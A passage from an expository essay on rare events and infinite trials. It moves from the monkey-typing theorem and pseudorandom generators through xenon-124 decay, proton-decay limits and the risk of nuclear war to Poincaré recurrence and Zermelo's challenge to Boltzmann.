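The chance of success drops abruptly from almost certain to almost zero as the text gets longer. By the same formula, the chimpanzees would almost certainly type "To be, or not to be, that is the question:" before the heat death, and would do so about 6 × 10^50 times on average. Each attempt at those 42 characters succeeds with a probability of about 10^−62, so this is another event far below Borel's cosmic limit that we should expect to happen given enough attempts. Adding the next line of the speech brings the total to 84 characters and lowers the probability that they ever type the passage to about 1 in 200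 billion.

Most of the assumptions about the chimpanzees hardly matter. If each of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe were a chimpanzee pressing 10^43 keys a second for the same 10^100 years, the probability of their typing Shakespeare's complete works would rise to about 3 × 10^−7,448,136. More typists, faster typing and more time all multiply the number of trials, which changes the exponent by a hundred or so out of more than seven million.

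The length of the text and the number of keys matter much more, because they determine the exponent. If the average word took up 5.6 characters instead of 5.7, the exponent for Shakespeare would change by about 130,000, so the last five digits of the published exponents mean very little. Using 26 keys instead of 30 would change the exponent by about 313,000. Neither change affects the conclusion, since the probability remains negligible.

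It also doesn't matter much that real typists wouldn't press every key equally often. Shafer and Vovk relate that the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard made a similar point about throwing sand out of a cup. Some grains may be more likely than others to land first, but the chance that any particular grain does is still negligible. In 1979 the Yale physicist William Bennett simulated monkeys whose typing followed the letter patterns of English, and of Shakespeare in particular. Their closest match to "To be or not to be, that is the question" began "TO DEA NOW NAT TO BE WILL".

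Woodcock and Falletta conclude that the infinite theorem is misleading in a finite universe, and they place it among paradoxes in which infinite and finite results contradict each other. "Misleading" seems fair, but the two results don't contradict each other, since both come from the same formula.

The physicists Charles Kittel and Herbert Kroemer were more careful in their textbook *Thermal Physics*, writing that the probability of *Hamlet* is "zero in any operational sense of an event". Zero is an excellent approximation in this operational sense, as a guide to what anyone will observe. But using it in the theorem would be a serious mistake, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0, while infinitely many copies of 10^−183,947 add up to infinity. Patrick Glynn, a writer whom Robson criticizes, made this mistake when he claimed that the monkey's chance on any given day is literally zero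 and so concluded that an infinity of days would make no difference.

### Six macaques and a keyboard

All these calculations assume that the typing is random. In 2002, lecturers and students from the University of Plymouth put a keyboard in an enclosure with six Celebes crested macaques at Paignton Zoo in England. Scientific American reports that the monkeys produced five pages in more than seven weeks, almost entirely filled with the letter S. The leading male hit the keyboard with a stone, and others urinated on it. Mike Phillips, who directed the university institute involved, called the project mainly performance art and concluded that monkeys "are not random generators".

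Five pages are plenty of evidence that the usual model, in which keystrokes are independent and equally likely, doesn't fit these typists. On a keyboard with 30 keys, that model gives a probability of about 3 × 10^−30 that any particular 20 keystrokes are all S.

It is harder to say whether a weaker model would fit. Suppose a macaque hits S 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the other 29 keys. If it does this forever, it will still type *Hamlet* with probability 1, although the expected wait has more than twice as many digits as it would if all 30 keys were equally likely. Now suppose instead that the chance of its nth keystroke being anything other than S is 1/n². These chances have a finite sum, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma it almost surely types only finitely many other letters. After that it types S forever, and the probability that it ever produces *Hamlet*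 is below 1. We can't tell from five pages of S, or even five million, which of these models is right, because they differ in how the monkey behaves over the unlimited future.

### A generator that repeats itself

A website that opened in 2003 simulated a large population of monkeys typing and reported a match with 24 characters of *Henry IV, Part 2* after about 2.7 × 10^39 monkey-years. Rather than generate all that typing, the program used random numbers to decide when a match should occur and then filled in the matching text.

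Most such programs take their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator, which uses a fixed rule to calculate each number from an internal state. A common one is the Mersenne Twister. The documentation for Python's *random* module describes it as one of the most extensively tested generators in existence, but also as "completely deterministic". It gives the period, the number of steps before the sequence repeats, as 2^19937 − 1, or about 4 × 10^6,001.

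Suppose we turn each number into one of 26 letters and let the program run forever. The state at the start of a text determines every letter that follows, so the program can produce at most one 130,000-letter text for each position in the cycle, which is fewer than 2^19937 texts. There are 26^130,000 possible texts of that length, or about 2^611,057, so the program can produce at most a fraction of about 2^(−591,000) of them, however long it runs. Some texts must already be missing at 4,242 letters, the shortest length at which there are more possible texts than positions.

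A list of 2,081 items has more possible orders than Python's generator has starting states, so a shuffle can never produce some of them. The generator's long period makes this limit easy to overlook. In 2013 a contributor to Python's bug tracker argued that the generator supplies more than enough random bits before repeating to shuffle any list a computer could hold into any order. Tim Peters (2013) replied that the limit depends on the number of starting states, because the starting state determines the whole shuffle.

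A random starting state doesn't help, because every usable state lies on the same cycle. The program types *Hamlet* once per cycle forever if the play is somewhere on that cycle, and never types it otherwise. Which of these is true is a fact of arithmetic that nobody knows. Borel thought it legitimate to give the billionth digit of π a probability of 1/10 of being a 3, because no one in 1928 could calculate it. If we likewise treat the texts on the cycle as an arbitrary selection from all possible texts, our credence that *Hamlet* is among them should be at most about 2^(−591,000).

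A truly random typist who typed as many letters as there are steps in the program's cycle would have about the same chance as the program of producing *Hamlet*. At a billion letters per second, that would take more than 10^5,000 years, so no one could wait long enough to see their chances differ. After that, the program repeats its earlier output, while the random typist keeps getting new chances and the probability of eventual success is 1.

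## Xenon and proton decay: rare events in a finite number of trials

A monkey's chance of typing *Hamlet* is so small that no realistic number of attempts would make success likely. Some other events are also very unlikely in a single trial, but physicists can collect enough trials to observe them. An atom of xenon-124, a rare form of xenon, has about 1 chance in 2.6 × 10^22 of undergoing a particular kind of decay in a given year. Physicists predicted this decay, and in 2019 they reported detecting it.

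### The decay and how to detect it

In double electron capture, a nucleus absorbs two of the atom's electrons at once, and two of its protons turn into neutrons. Two neutrinos escape with nearly all the energy. The captured electrons leave two gaps, usually in the innermost shell (the K shell). As other electrons fill these gaps, the atom emits X-rays and electrons with a total energy of 64.3 kiloelectronvolts (keV), the only signal a detector can pick up.

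The Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces, allows this decay, so physicists had good reason to think its chance was above 0. They disagreed about its size because different models of the nucleus gave different answers.

XENON1T was a dark matter detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy that held 3.2 tonnes of liquid xenon. *First observation of two-neutrino double electron capture in 124Xe with XENON1T* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2019) reports 126 decays, give or take 29, in 177.7 days of data from the innermost 1.5 tonnes. The calculated half-life is 1.8 × 10^22 years, with a statistical uncertainty of 0.5 × 10^22 years. This is more than a trillion times the age of the universe.

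Nobody can identify a particular event in the data as a xenon-124 decay. The researchers inferred the number of decays from a peak in the energy readings, so they needed to know what the readings would look like without those decays. Most other events came from traces of radioactivity in the xenon and the detector, and were spread over a wide range of energies. Iodine-125 was a bigger problem because it produces a peak at 67.3 keV, very close to the one they were looking for. It forms after neutrons used for calibration strike xenon-124. The researchers measured how fast the purification system removed it and discarded data recorded soon after calibrations. They estimated that about 10 iodine decays remained, and the final fit gave 9.

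The researchers also hid the readings between 56 and 72 keV from themselves until they had settled the background model and the rules for selecting data. This meets the requirement of Cournot's principle that someone name the event in advance. The peak had a significance of 4.4 standard deviations, so background alone would produce one that large with a probability of roughly 5 in a million. But the procedure wasn't perfectly blind. The researchers could study the iodine's long-term behaviour only after uncovering the hidden readings, and they then cut the data from 214.3 days to 177.7. This flaw justified some caution in 2019, but later measurements have made it unimportant.

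### Many atoms instead of many years

A tonne of xenon contains about 4.6 × 10^27 atoms, of which roughly 1 in 1,050 is xenon-124. That gives N ≈ 4.4 × 10^24. To get the chance p that one atom decays in a year, we use the definition of a half-life T, which is the time in which an atom has an even chance of decaying. So (1 − p)^T = 1/2, and for small p this gives

p ≈ 0.693/T = 0.693/(1.8 × 10^22) ≈ 3.9 × 10^−23.

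The expected number of decays per tonne per year is therefore

Np ≈ (4.4 × 10^24) × (3.9 × 10^−23) ≈ 170.

The finite formula gives a probability of about e^(−170), or 10^−74, that a tonne of xenon goes a year without such a decay. This result doesn't require an endless series of trials, because the expected number of decays, Np, is already about 170. The actual number would usually be within about 26 of that.

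This calculation replaces one atom observed for 4.4 × 10^24 years with 4.4 × 10^24 atoms observed for one year. This is valid if the atoms are alike and decay independently. The researchers checked whether the events were spread evenly through the xenon and whether their number grew in proportion to the observing time, as this model implies.

Taken literally, the half-life means that half of the atoms will have decayed after 1.8 × 10^22 years. Nobody has observed this, and it assumes that each atom's yearly chance of decay will stay the same for all that time. The claim that a particular atom will eventually decay, with probability 1, requires a stronger assumption about the endless future. If the atom's chance shrank fast enough, as in the series of trials with chances 1/n², it might never decay. The prediction of 170 decays next year requires only that the present rate continue for another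 year.

### Testing the prediction

The half-life from 2019 covers only captures of two K-shell electrons. Aprile, Abe and colleagues (2022), in *Double-Weak Decays of 124Xe and 136Xe in the XENON1T and XENONnT Experiments*, added more XENON1T data and included captures from other shells. They estimated that 72% of captures take both electrons from the K shell. For all captures together, they measured a half-life of 1.1 × 10^22 years, or about 300 decays per tonne per year, with a significance of 7.0 standard deviations. Much of their data was the same as in 2019, so this was not an independent confirmation.

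LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ), a separate detector in South Dakota, also measured the decay of xenon-124. Aalbers, Akerib and colleagues (2025), in *Two-neutrino double electron capture of 124Xe in the first LUX-ZEPLIN exposure*, used 5.5 tonnes of xenon over 96.4 days, in which about 400 decays should have occurred at the half-life from 2022. They detected the decay with a significance of 8.3 standard deviations and measured a half-life of 1.09 × 10^22 years, almost the same as the earlier value. They also dealt with iodine-125 differently, using the dates of events as well as their energies, because the iodine fades within days of a calibration while xenon-124 decays at a steady rate.

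The newest figure comes from XENONnT, the larger successor to XENON1T. *First Measurement of Solar Neutrinos through Elastic Neutrino-Electron Scattering* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2026) reports a xenon-124 half-life of (8.4 ± 0.9) × 10^21 years. The team had to account for xenon-124 decays while looking for neutrinos from the Sun, and fitted about 790 of them. The half-life is somewhat shorter than the earlier values but statistically compatible with them. The difference affects how many decays to expect, but has no practical bearing on whether any will occur.

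### Protons that have not been seen to decay

As far as anyone knows, protons last forever. But grand unified theories, which treat three of the forces of nature as aspects of a single force, generally give each proton a small chance of decaying. It could turn into a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and a neutral pion, a particle that quickly becomes light. Nicola Fulvio Calabria writes in *Baryon Number Violation* (2025) that discovering proton decay would be direct evidence of physics beyond the Standard Model.

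Since 1996, physicists have looked for such decays with Super-Kamiokande, a tank of 50,000 tonnes of water in a Japanese mine. Each kiloton (thousand tonnes) of water contains about 3.3 × 10^32 protons, and light sensors around the water would detect the flashes from a decay. *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0*, by Shiozawa, Viren and colleagues, gives the first limit below. The others come from *Search for Proton Decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2009) and two later papers with the same title, from 2016 and 2020. In the titles, p is a proton, e+ a positron, π0 a neutral pion and μ+ an antimuon.

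| Year | Exposure (kiloton-years) | Protons × years | Lower limit on lifetime (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.5 | 8.5 × 10^33 | 1.6 × 10^33 |
| 2009 | 140.9 | 4.7 × 10^34 | 8.2 × 10^33 |
| 2016 | 306 | 1.0 × 10^35 | 1.6 × 10^34 |
| 2020 | 450 | 1.5 × 10^35 | 2.4 × 10^34 |

These limits, at 90% confidence, are for decay into a positron and a neutral pion. "Lifetime" means 1 divided by the yearly chance of decaying in this way, so the limit in the last row means that chance is below 1 in 2.4 × 10^34. The 2016 search found no candidate events for this kind of decay.

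A proton might also decay in other ways, and each needs its own search. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0* (2026) covers decays that produce two pions and gives limits of 7.2 × 10^33 and 4.5 × 10^33 years. *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton* (2026) covers decays that produce a charged antilepton and an invisible particle, and its limit when the antilepton is a positron is only 1.72 × 10^33 years. Both searches used about 401 kiloton-years of data and found no significant excess over the events that atmospheric neutrinos produce. The last limit is much weaker partly because a lone positron is hard to tell apart from one of these neutrino events.

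### The rule of three

We can work out roughly how a search that finds nothing leads to a limit. Suppose that N independent trials, each with the same unknown chance p, produce no events. By the finite formula, the probability of this is about e^(−Np). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, a value of p above 3/N would have given this result a probability below 5%. The **rule of three** therefore sets the 95% upper bound on p at

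3/N.

For 90% confidence, the bound is 2.3/N, because e^(−2.3) is about 0.1.

In the 2016 search, N was about 1.0 × 10^35, counting one proton observed for one year as one trial. If the search could have recognized every decay, the 90% bound would have been about 2.3 × 10^−35 per year, and the lower limit on the lifetime about 4.4 × 10^34 years. The published limit is just over a third of that. The search misses some decays, for example when an oxygen nucleus absorbs the pion before it escapes, so the effective number of trials is smaller.

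A bound like this can be wrong. Data from XMASS, a Japanese xenon detector, put the half-life of xenon-124 for K-shell captures above 2.1 × 10^22 years at 90% confidence. The 2022 analysis implies about 1.5 × 10^22 years, and the LZ researchers also note that their result conflicts with the XMASS limit. A method that gives 90% limits should fail up to about one time in ten, so one such failure is not very surprising.

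### What a search that finds nothing leaves open

The bound 3/N shrinks as N grows but never reaches 0, and a probability of 0 always satisfies it. Suppose two machines have each drawn a million numbers without a 7. One can never draw a 7, and the other draws one once in a billion draws on average. The rule gives both machines the same bound, 3 in a million.

Suppose that a proton has the same chance p of decaying every year, forever. By the theorem, it eventually decays with probability 1 if p is above 0, but it never decays if p is 0. Physicists don't know whether p is above 0, and they can't use the theorem to find out.

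A search can still count heavily against a particular theory. If the proton's lifetime were 5 × 10^33 years, the 2016 search should have detected about seven decays, and the probability of seeing none would have been below 1 in 1,000. If the lifetime were 10^40 years, the expected number would have been about 0.000004, so finding none is almost no evidence against a theory that predicts that lifetime. In an endless series of trials, a proton decay has probability 1 under both theories, but only the first predicts enough decays for Super-Kamiokande to detect.

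Someone might try to avoid the problem by spreading their credence evenly over all values of p from 0 to 1. This gives p = 0 a credence of 0, so they are certain from the start that protons can decay. If they also assume that p never changes, the theorem makes them certain that any given proton will decay eventually. No number of failed searches would change this, because a credence of 0 in p = 0 can't rise. Their certainty comes from how they first spread their credence, not from experiments.

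### A measured chance and an assumed one

Xenon-124 decay also went undetected at first. In *Search for Two-Neutrino Double Electron Capture of 124Xe with XENON100*, Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues (2016) found no significant excess with an earlier, smaller detector, so they could conclude only that the half-life was above 6.5 × 10^20 years. At the rate measured in 2022, about six decays would have taken place in the xenon they used, too few to stand out from the background.

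The Standard Model already implied that xenon-124 could decay, and physicists had seen signs of the same process in krypton-78 and barium-130. The theories that give protons a positive chance of decaying don't have that kind of support, so the xenon result doesn't show that we need only a larger detector to see a proton decay.

Even when a chance is almost certainly positive, a guess about its size can be badly wrong. In *Measuring Double-Electron Capture with Liquid Xenon Experiments* (2013), Mei, Marshall and colleagues predicted about 115 xenon-124 decays in LUX, a predecessor of LZ, by assuming a half-life of 2.9 × 10^21 years. The half-life measured in 2022 is nearly four times as long, which would reduce their prediction to about 30. The LUX researchers were able to set only a lower limit on the half-life.

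Anyone with a tonne of xenon can expect a few hundred double electron captures in the coming year. A measured p, a counted N and a checked background justify this expectation. For protons, physicists have a very large N and a closely studied background, but no measured p. A larger detector, Hyper-Kamiokande, may provide one. In 2025, Calabria gave its planned starting date as 2027 and its usable mass as 186 kilotons, enough to match the exposure of the 2020 search in about two and a half years. Calabria expects it to be sensitive to lifetimes of up to 10^35 years. If it detects several clear decays, physicists can estimate p and predict how many more to expect, as they already do for xenon. If it detects none, the upper bound on p will fall, but p could still be 0.

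## Nuclear war and the claim that it is inevitable

In December 1960 the British novelist and scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that scientists knew, "with the certainty of statistical truth", that if enough different states made enough nuclear weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. He said that a dozen or more states could build nuclear bombs within about six years, and that without an agreement to restrict nuclear arms, some of the bombs would go off within ten years at most. The Federation of American Scientists printed excerpts from his address, "The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science".

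China tested its first bomb in 1964, as Snow expected. But the Cato Institute's *Nuclear Alarmism* notes that very few of the dozens of capable countries that have considered building nuclear arsenals have done so. By 1970 the nuclear powers had set off hundreds of bombs in tests, but none had exploded by accident or in an attack since 1945. There had been close calls, including at least ten accidents with nuclear weapons by an early count in Time magazine. In one, a B-52 bomber jettisoned a 24-megaton bomb, which searchers reportedly found in a field with five of its six safety interlocks triggered. However, Snow's condition was only partly met, because three of the nuclear powers agreed in 1963 to stop all but underground tests.

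Snow's general claim holds for independent trials, but statistics alone couldn't have given him his ten-year deadline. How many weapons are "enough" depends on the chance that each one goes off, and he gave no figure for that. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union had about 50,000 nuclear weapons between them. If each had had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of exploding by accident, there would have been about five such explosions a year. If the chance had been one in a billion, there would have been about one every 20,000 years.

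*Atomic Obsession* (Mueller 2010) lists the ten-year forecast among nuclear predictions that failed. Another is a scientist's 1974 suggestion that a nuclear explosion would kill a lot of people every four or five years. At that rate, about eight such explosions would be expected by 2010, and the probability of none would be about 3 in 10,000. Forecasts like these can be shown wrong because they give dates or rates, but the claim that nuclear war will happen eventually is much harder to test.

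### Russian roulette with many chambers

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote in *Has Man a Future?* (1961) that an accidental war was not very probable in any given month, but that over the expected length of the cold war it "becomes almost a certainty". He described how American bombers had started towards the Soviet Union after radar stations mistook flights of wild birds, and once the moon, for Soviet missiles.

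Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who co-invented public-key cryptography, developed the argument further. In *Nuclear War*, an essay from the 1980s, he imagined someone playing Russian roulette every day. With one bullet in a six-chambered revolver, the player will soon die. With 600 chambers, the player can expect to live a hundred times as long, but will still die in the end.

Hellman compared every small war, false alert and stray test missile to pulling the trigger of a nuclear gun. Most of these events are far less dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for which President Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, but there are many of them. The United States alone had 3,703 low-level false alerts in 1979 and the first half of 1980. Hellman concluded that over a century these small probabilities make nuclear war "virtually inevitable".

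Hellman has since estimated that a child born in 2009 had at least a 10% risk of dying early because of nuclear war, according to *Chance of nuclear war is greater than you think* (2009). A 10% risk spread evenly over 80 years is about 1 chance in 760 per year. In *Rethinking National Security*, he noted that even 1 chance in 500 per year adds up to nearly 1 in 6 over a lifetime. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), a course handout by Hellman, compared the danger from a full-scale war expected once in 1,000 years to that of skydiving twice a week.

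Hellman (2022) gave higher figures in *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, estimating that the risk of nuclear war was equivalent to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before Russia invaded Ukraine, and once a year during the war. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a risk of about 1.2% a year before the invasion and 17% a year during the war. Five years at the higher rate would give a 60% chance of nuclear war.

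### Constant and falling risks

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% every year, independently of what happened before, the chance of a century without nuclear war is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one nuclear war is therefore about 63% over a century and 1 over endless time.

Now suppose that the risk starts at 1% and falls steadily, halving every ten years. Each year's risk is then about 0.933 times the previous year's, and the yearly risks add up to

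0.01 + 0.00933 + 0.00871 + … ≈ 0.149.

Every future year carries some risk of nuclear war, but the chance that one ever happens is only about 14%. The yearly risks have a finite sum, so the first Borel–Cantelli lemma applies, not the second.

A risk can also keep falling, but too slowly to leave a positive chance of permanent peace, as in the trials with chances 1/n. If the risk is 1/100 in the first year, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third and so on, the chance of peace through year N is 99/(99 + N), which approaches 0 as N grows. The table gives the chance of at least one nuclear war under each pattern.

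| Years | Constant 1% | Falling slowly (1/100, 1/101, …) | Halving every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 33.6% | 13.5% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 83.5% | 13.9% |
| Endless | 100% | 100% | 13.9% |

Even a finite sum doesn't guarantee safety. If the risk took fifty years to halve instead of ten, the chance that war ever came would be about 52%.

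### What decades of peace can tell us

The probability of eighty years without nuclear war is about 45% if the risk is a constant 1% a year, and about 86% if it starts at 1% a year and halves every ten years. Such a record therefore favours the second pattern by a factor of less than two. A much longer record would distinguish these two patterns, but no finite record can show whether the yearly risks have a finite sum.

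To see why, suppose that the risk of nuclear war is 0.1% a year for the first 80 years. In one model it stays at that level forever, and in another it halves every ten years from then on. Both models give the same probability to anything that could happen in the first 80 years. But if those years are peaceful, the probability of a later war is 100% in the first model and about 1.4% in the second. We can build a similar pair of models for a record of any length.

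*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) examines wars between states from 1823 to 2003, including the "long peace" after the Second World War, when large wars became less frequent. In simulations where large wars started at a constant average rate, most histories contained a peace at least as long and as quiet. The long peace is therefore weak evidence that the risk has fallen. The simulations show that a constant rate fits the record, but they don't prove that the rate is constant. If it is, a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War has a 43% chance of happening in any given century.

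The record does limit how high a constant risk could be. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *How confident should a nuclear optimist be?* argues that 64 years without nuclear war justify projecting the peace only 21 years ahead with 95% confidence, or 14 years with 99% confidence. The first figure matches the rule of three, which puts the upper bound on the yearly risk at 3/64, or about 4.7%. At that rate, the average wait for a war would be about 21 years. The same record is also compatible with a yearly risk of 1%, one in a million or 0, so it doesn't mean that we should expect war within 21 years.

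### Years are not separate draws

We can't treat the years as independent trials, because leaders, weapons and alliances carry over from one year to the next. A single crisis can make several years in a row more dangerous, and a near miss can make later years safer. In 1963, for example, after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line for emergencies.

Hellman's argument, like the monkey theorem, doesn't require independence. It requires only that each year's chance of war, whatever has happened before, never falls below some fixed level, such as 1%. That is a strong factual premise, because it means that no reforms, treaties or political changes will ever push the risk below that level.

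It also matters whether we know the size of the risk. Suppose the yearly risk is constant, but we think it equally likely to be 1% or 0.01%, for an average of 0.505%. If we knew the risk was exactly 0.505%, the chance of getting through 1,000 years without war would be about 0.6%. With our uncertainty, it is about 45%, because 1,000 years without war is quite likely if the true risk is 0.01%.

We should also lower our estimate of the risk as peaceful years go by. After 80 of them, our credence in the 1% figure should fall from 50% to about 31%, and our estimate of the next year's risk from 0.505% to about 0.32%. The world hasn't become safer in this example, and eventual war still has probability 1, because both possible risks are constant and above 0. But if we also gave some credence to a risk that falls fast enough, our credence in eventual war would be below 1. For example, someone who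 starts with equal credence in a constant 1% risk and in a risk that starts at 1% and halves every ten years should have a credence of about 57% in eventual war.

### Can anyone estimate the yearly risk?

Hellman has compared 66 years without nuclear war to 66 tails in a row and agrees that the chance of heads is hard to estimate from this alone. He thinks risk analysis can extract more information from the historical record. In 2008, after searching for studies of how often nuclear deterrence fails and finding none, he made a preliminary analysis of one way it could fail. He asked how people could reject changes in nuclear policy as too risky without knowing how risky the current policy was.

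Hellman and Cerf (2021), in *An existential discussion*, agree that the United States needs to understand the risk of nuclear war, but disagree about whether this requires a quantitative analysis. Vinton Cerf, who co-invented the internet's basic protocols, doubts that it does. His doubt is reasonable, since informed forecasters can give very different probabilities for the same event. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) collects forecasts from after the invasion of Ukraine. In October 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 16% chance that Russia would detonate a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Six weeks later, another group, Good Judgment, gave 5%.

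Events in the six weeks between the forecasts may explain some of that gap, but it is still large for a well-defined event only a year away. Forecasters looking a century ahead also have to allow for governments and weapons that don't exist yet. Rough estimates can still be useful. An estimate of around 1% a year would be alarming even if the true figure were a third of that, because 0.33% a year still gives about a 28% chance of war in a century. But no estimate of this year's risk can show whether the yearly risks over endless time have an infinite sum.

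### A warning with a condition

Russell and Hellman both attached conditions to their predictions. Russell considered war nearly certain for as long as the great powers kept to a policy of instant retaliation, and Hellman wrote that "we cannot continue on our present course forever." Their predictions are best read as warnings that the risk must fall, and keep falling fast enough for its sum over time to stay finite. Continued peace wouldn't refute these warnings, since it could mean that people had heeded them.

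Hellman applied the warning too strictly when he wrote that halving the number of weapons would not change the inevitability of war. If halving the arsenals cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, the probability of war over endless time would still be 1. But the chance of war within a century would fall from 63% to 39%, which would matter a great deal to the people living in that century.

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument about existential risks, which are risks of extinction or another permanent disaster that would destroy humanity's long-term potential. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he reasons that natural risks must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, because humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. He thinks nuclear weapons and later technologies have made the total risk much higher. In his book *The Precipice* (2020), he calls this situation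 unsustainable.

Ord's goal is existential security, a state in which the risk "is low and stays low". *What is existential security?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets this as requiring a yearly risk that either keeps falling indefinitely or is extremely low and roughly stable. Neither guarantees safety over endless time. Catastrophe eventually happens with probability 1 if the yearly risk stays constant at any level above 0, or if it falls as slowly as 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 and so on. Over a finite period, a tiny constant risk may be good enough. One chance in a trillion per year adds up to only about 0.1% over a billion years.

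*What is existential security?* also gives two reasons to think that the risk could keep falling. Some safety measures keep working in later centuries, so a constant effort could continue to reduce the risk. Humanity may also run out of dangerous new technologies to invent. Nuclear weapons show why neither reason is decisive. As Hellman pointed out, even if every nuclear weapon were destroyed, people would still know how to build new ones, and a war would put them under great pressure to do so. A lasting fall in the risk would therefore depend on preventing major wars, or on agreements strong enough to survive them.

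## A gas returning to its starting state

Governments can change the yearly risk of nuclear war, but nobody can change the laws that molecules obey in a sealed box. The theorem eventually proved about such systems is narrower than the conclusion people had drawn long before it, which was that if the laws stay the same and time never ends, the molecules must eventually take up every possible arrangement, including one in which they are all in the left half of the box.

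### Trying every arrangement

In David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779, reproduced by Hume Texts Online), the character Philo revives what he calls the old Epicurean hypothesis. He supposes that the world consists of a finite number of particles that never stop moving. He argues that they can be arranged in only finitely many ways, so in endless time "every possible order or position must be tried an infinite number of times." He concludes that the present world, down to its smallest events, has existed before and will exist again.

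Friedrich Nietzsche gave a similar argument in an unpublished note of 1888. He argued that a fixed quantity of energy and a fixed number of "centres of force" allow only a finite number of combinations, so each will occur infinitely often in endless time. He added that each combination determines what follows it, so the world must repeat one identical cycle forever. Sinhababu points out in *Nietzsche on the Eternal Recurrence* that the note shares its two main premises, finite possibilities and infinite time, with a theorem by the French mathematician Henri Poincaré. Poincaré's work became famous when it won a prize on 21 January 1889, less than three weeks after the mental collapse that ended Nietzsche's career.

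Philo's conclusion doesn't follow from his premises. Suppose a system has only six states, and a fixed rule takes it from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1, and from 4 to 5 to 6 and back to 4. If it starts in state 1, it will keep returning there but never reach state 4. Besides, a particle can be anywhere along a line, so even one particle has infinitely many possible positions.

A system with infinitely many positions might never repeat itself. The German philosopher Georg Simmel showed this in 1907 with three wheels of equal size on one axle. Each wheel has a mark on its rim, and the three marks start in line under a stretched thread. The second wheel turns twice as fast as the first, and the third at 1/π times the speed of the first. The first two marks are both under the thread only when the first wheel has made a whole number of turns, n. By then the third wheel has made n/π turns, which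 is never a whole number because π is irrational. The three marks therefore never line up under the thread again.

They do come close, however. After 22 turns of the first wheel, the third has made about 7.003 turns, so its mark is about one degree past the thread. After 355 turns, the mark is less than 0.004 degrees past. The wheels also never reach most of the arrangements one could set by hand. For example, the second mark is never opposite the thread while the first is under it.

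### What Poincaré proved

Poincaré published his recurrence theorem in 1890, in a memoir on the motion of three bodies under gravity. To apply it to a gas, we describe the gas's exact state by listing the position and momentum of every molecule. For N molecules this takes 6N numbers, so we can think of each state as a point in a space with 6N dimensions, called phase space. A set of states then has a volume, just as a region of ordinary space does. The theorem has three conditions:

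- The system is isolated, so its present state and fixed laws determine all its later states.
- The states open to it have a finite total volume. In a sealed box, the walls limit the molecules' positions and the fixed energy limits their speeds.
- The motion preserves volume. If we take any set of states and let every one of them run for a minute, the resulting set has the same volume. By Liouville's theorem, this holds for systems that obey the standard equations of mechanics without friction.

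Under these conditions, the system returns arbitrarily close to its starting state, infinitely often, for all starting states except a set of volume 0.

*Proof.* Suppose we check the gas once a second. Let A be any region of states with a volume above 0, and let B be the set of states in A from which the gas never returns to A at a later check. Let B₁ be the set of states that B turns into after one second, B₂ the set after two seconds, and so on. No two of these sets overlap. If a state belonged to both B₂ and B₅, say, we could trace it back two seconds to a state in both B and B₃. But a state in B₃ began in B three seconds earlier, so a gas that started in B would have returned to A, which contradicts the definition of B. The sets B, B₁, B₂ and so on all have the same volume, so if that volume were above 0, enough of them together would exceed the finite total volume. So B has volume 0,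 and almost every state in A leads to at least one return.

If the gas returns only finitely often, there is a last visit. For each n, the states whose last visit comes at check n have volume 0, since the motion carries them into B. By countable additivity, all these states together have volume 0. We then divide phase space into smaller and smaller cells. Almost every state returns to its own cell at every stage, so it returns as close as we like to its starting point.

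As with heads from a fair coin, proving that the gas returns once requires only finite additivity, while proving that it returns infinitely often requires countable additivity. The second Borel–Cantelli lemma assumes independence, but the gas's states at successive checks are not independent, because the first determines all the rest. The proof relies instead on the preservation of volume.

Recurrence can fail when a condition is not met. A particle flying through endless empty space never comes back, because its possible states have infinite volume. A pendulum with friction comes to rest, because friction shrinks the volume of any set of its states. Sinhababu notes that the expansion of the universe probably rules out the recurrence that Nietzsche imagined.

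The theorem also establishes less than Hume's Philo or Nietzsche wanted. Simmel's wheels satisfy all its conditions but never reach most arrangements. To conclude that a system comes close to every state, we need a further premise, such as ergodicity, which implies that almost every path spends a share of its time in each region equal to that region's share of the volume. The theorem doesn't guarantee identical cycles either, because the gas returns only *near* its starting state, and small differences between two states of a gas soon grow into large ones. Sinhababu instead attributes this to a lack of determinism in Poincaré's theorem, but that seems mistaken, because the theorem concerns systems whose present state determines their future.

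Volchan (2006), in *Probability as typicality*, quotes a historian who judged this to be the first claim that mechanical systems have a property with probability 1. If so, it came nearly twenty years before Borel's theorem. The "probability" is a share of the volume of starting states, and Volchan adds that nothing in the system is random.

### Zermelo against Boltzmann

A gas confined to one half of a box spreads out when someone removes the partition, and nobody has ever seen one go back. The second law of thermodynamics generalizes such observations by stating that the entropy of an isolated system never decreases. The Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann tried to derive the law from the motion of molecules.

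In 1896 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo used Poincaré's theorem against Boltzmann. If the positions and speeds of the molecules determine the entropy, and they return almost to their original values, then the entropy must do the same, so it must fall after it has risen. According to the University of Maryland's *Poincare Recurrence Theorem*, Zermelo considered the second law an absolute truth, so he concluded that any theory of matter as particles obeying mechanics must be false.

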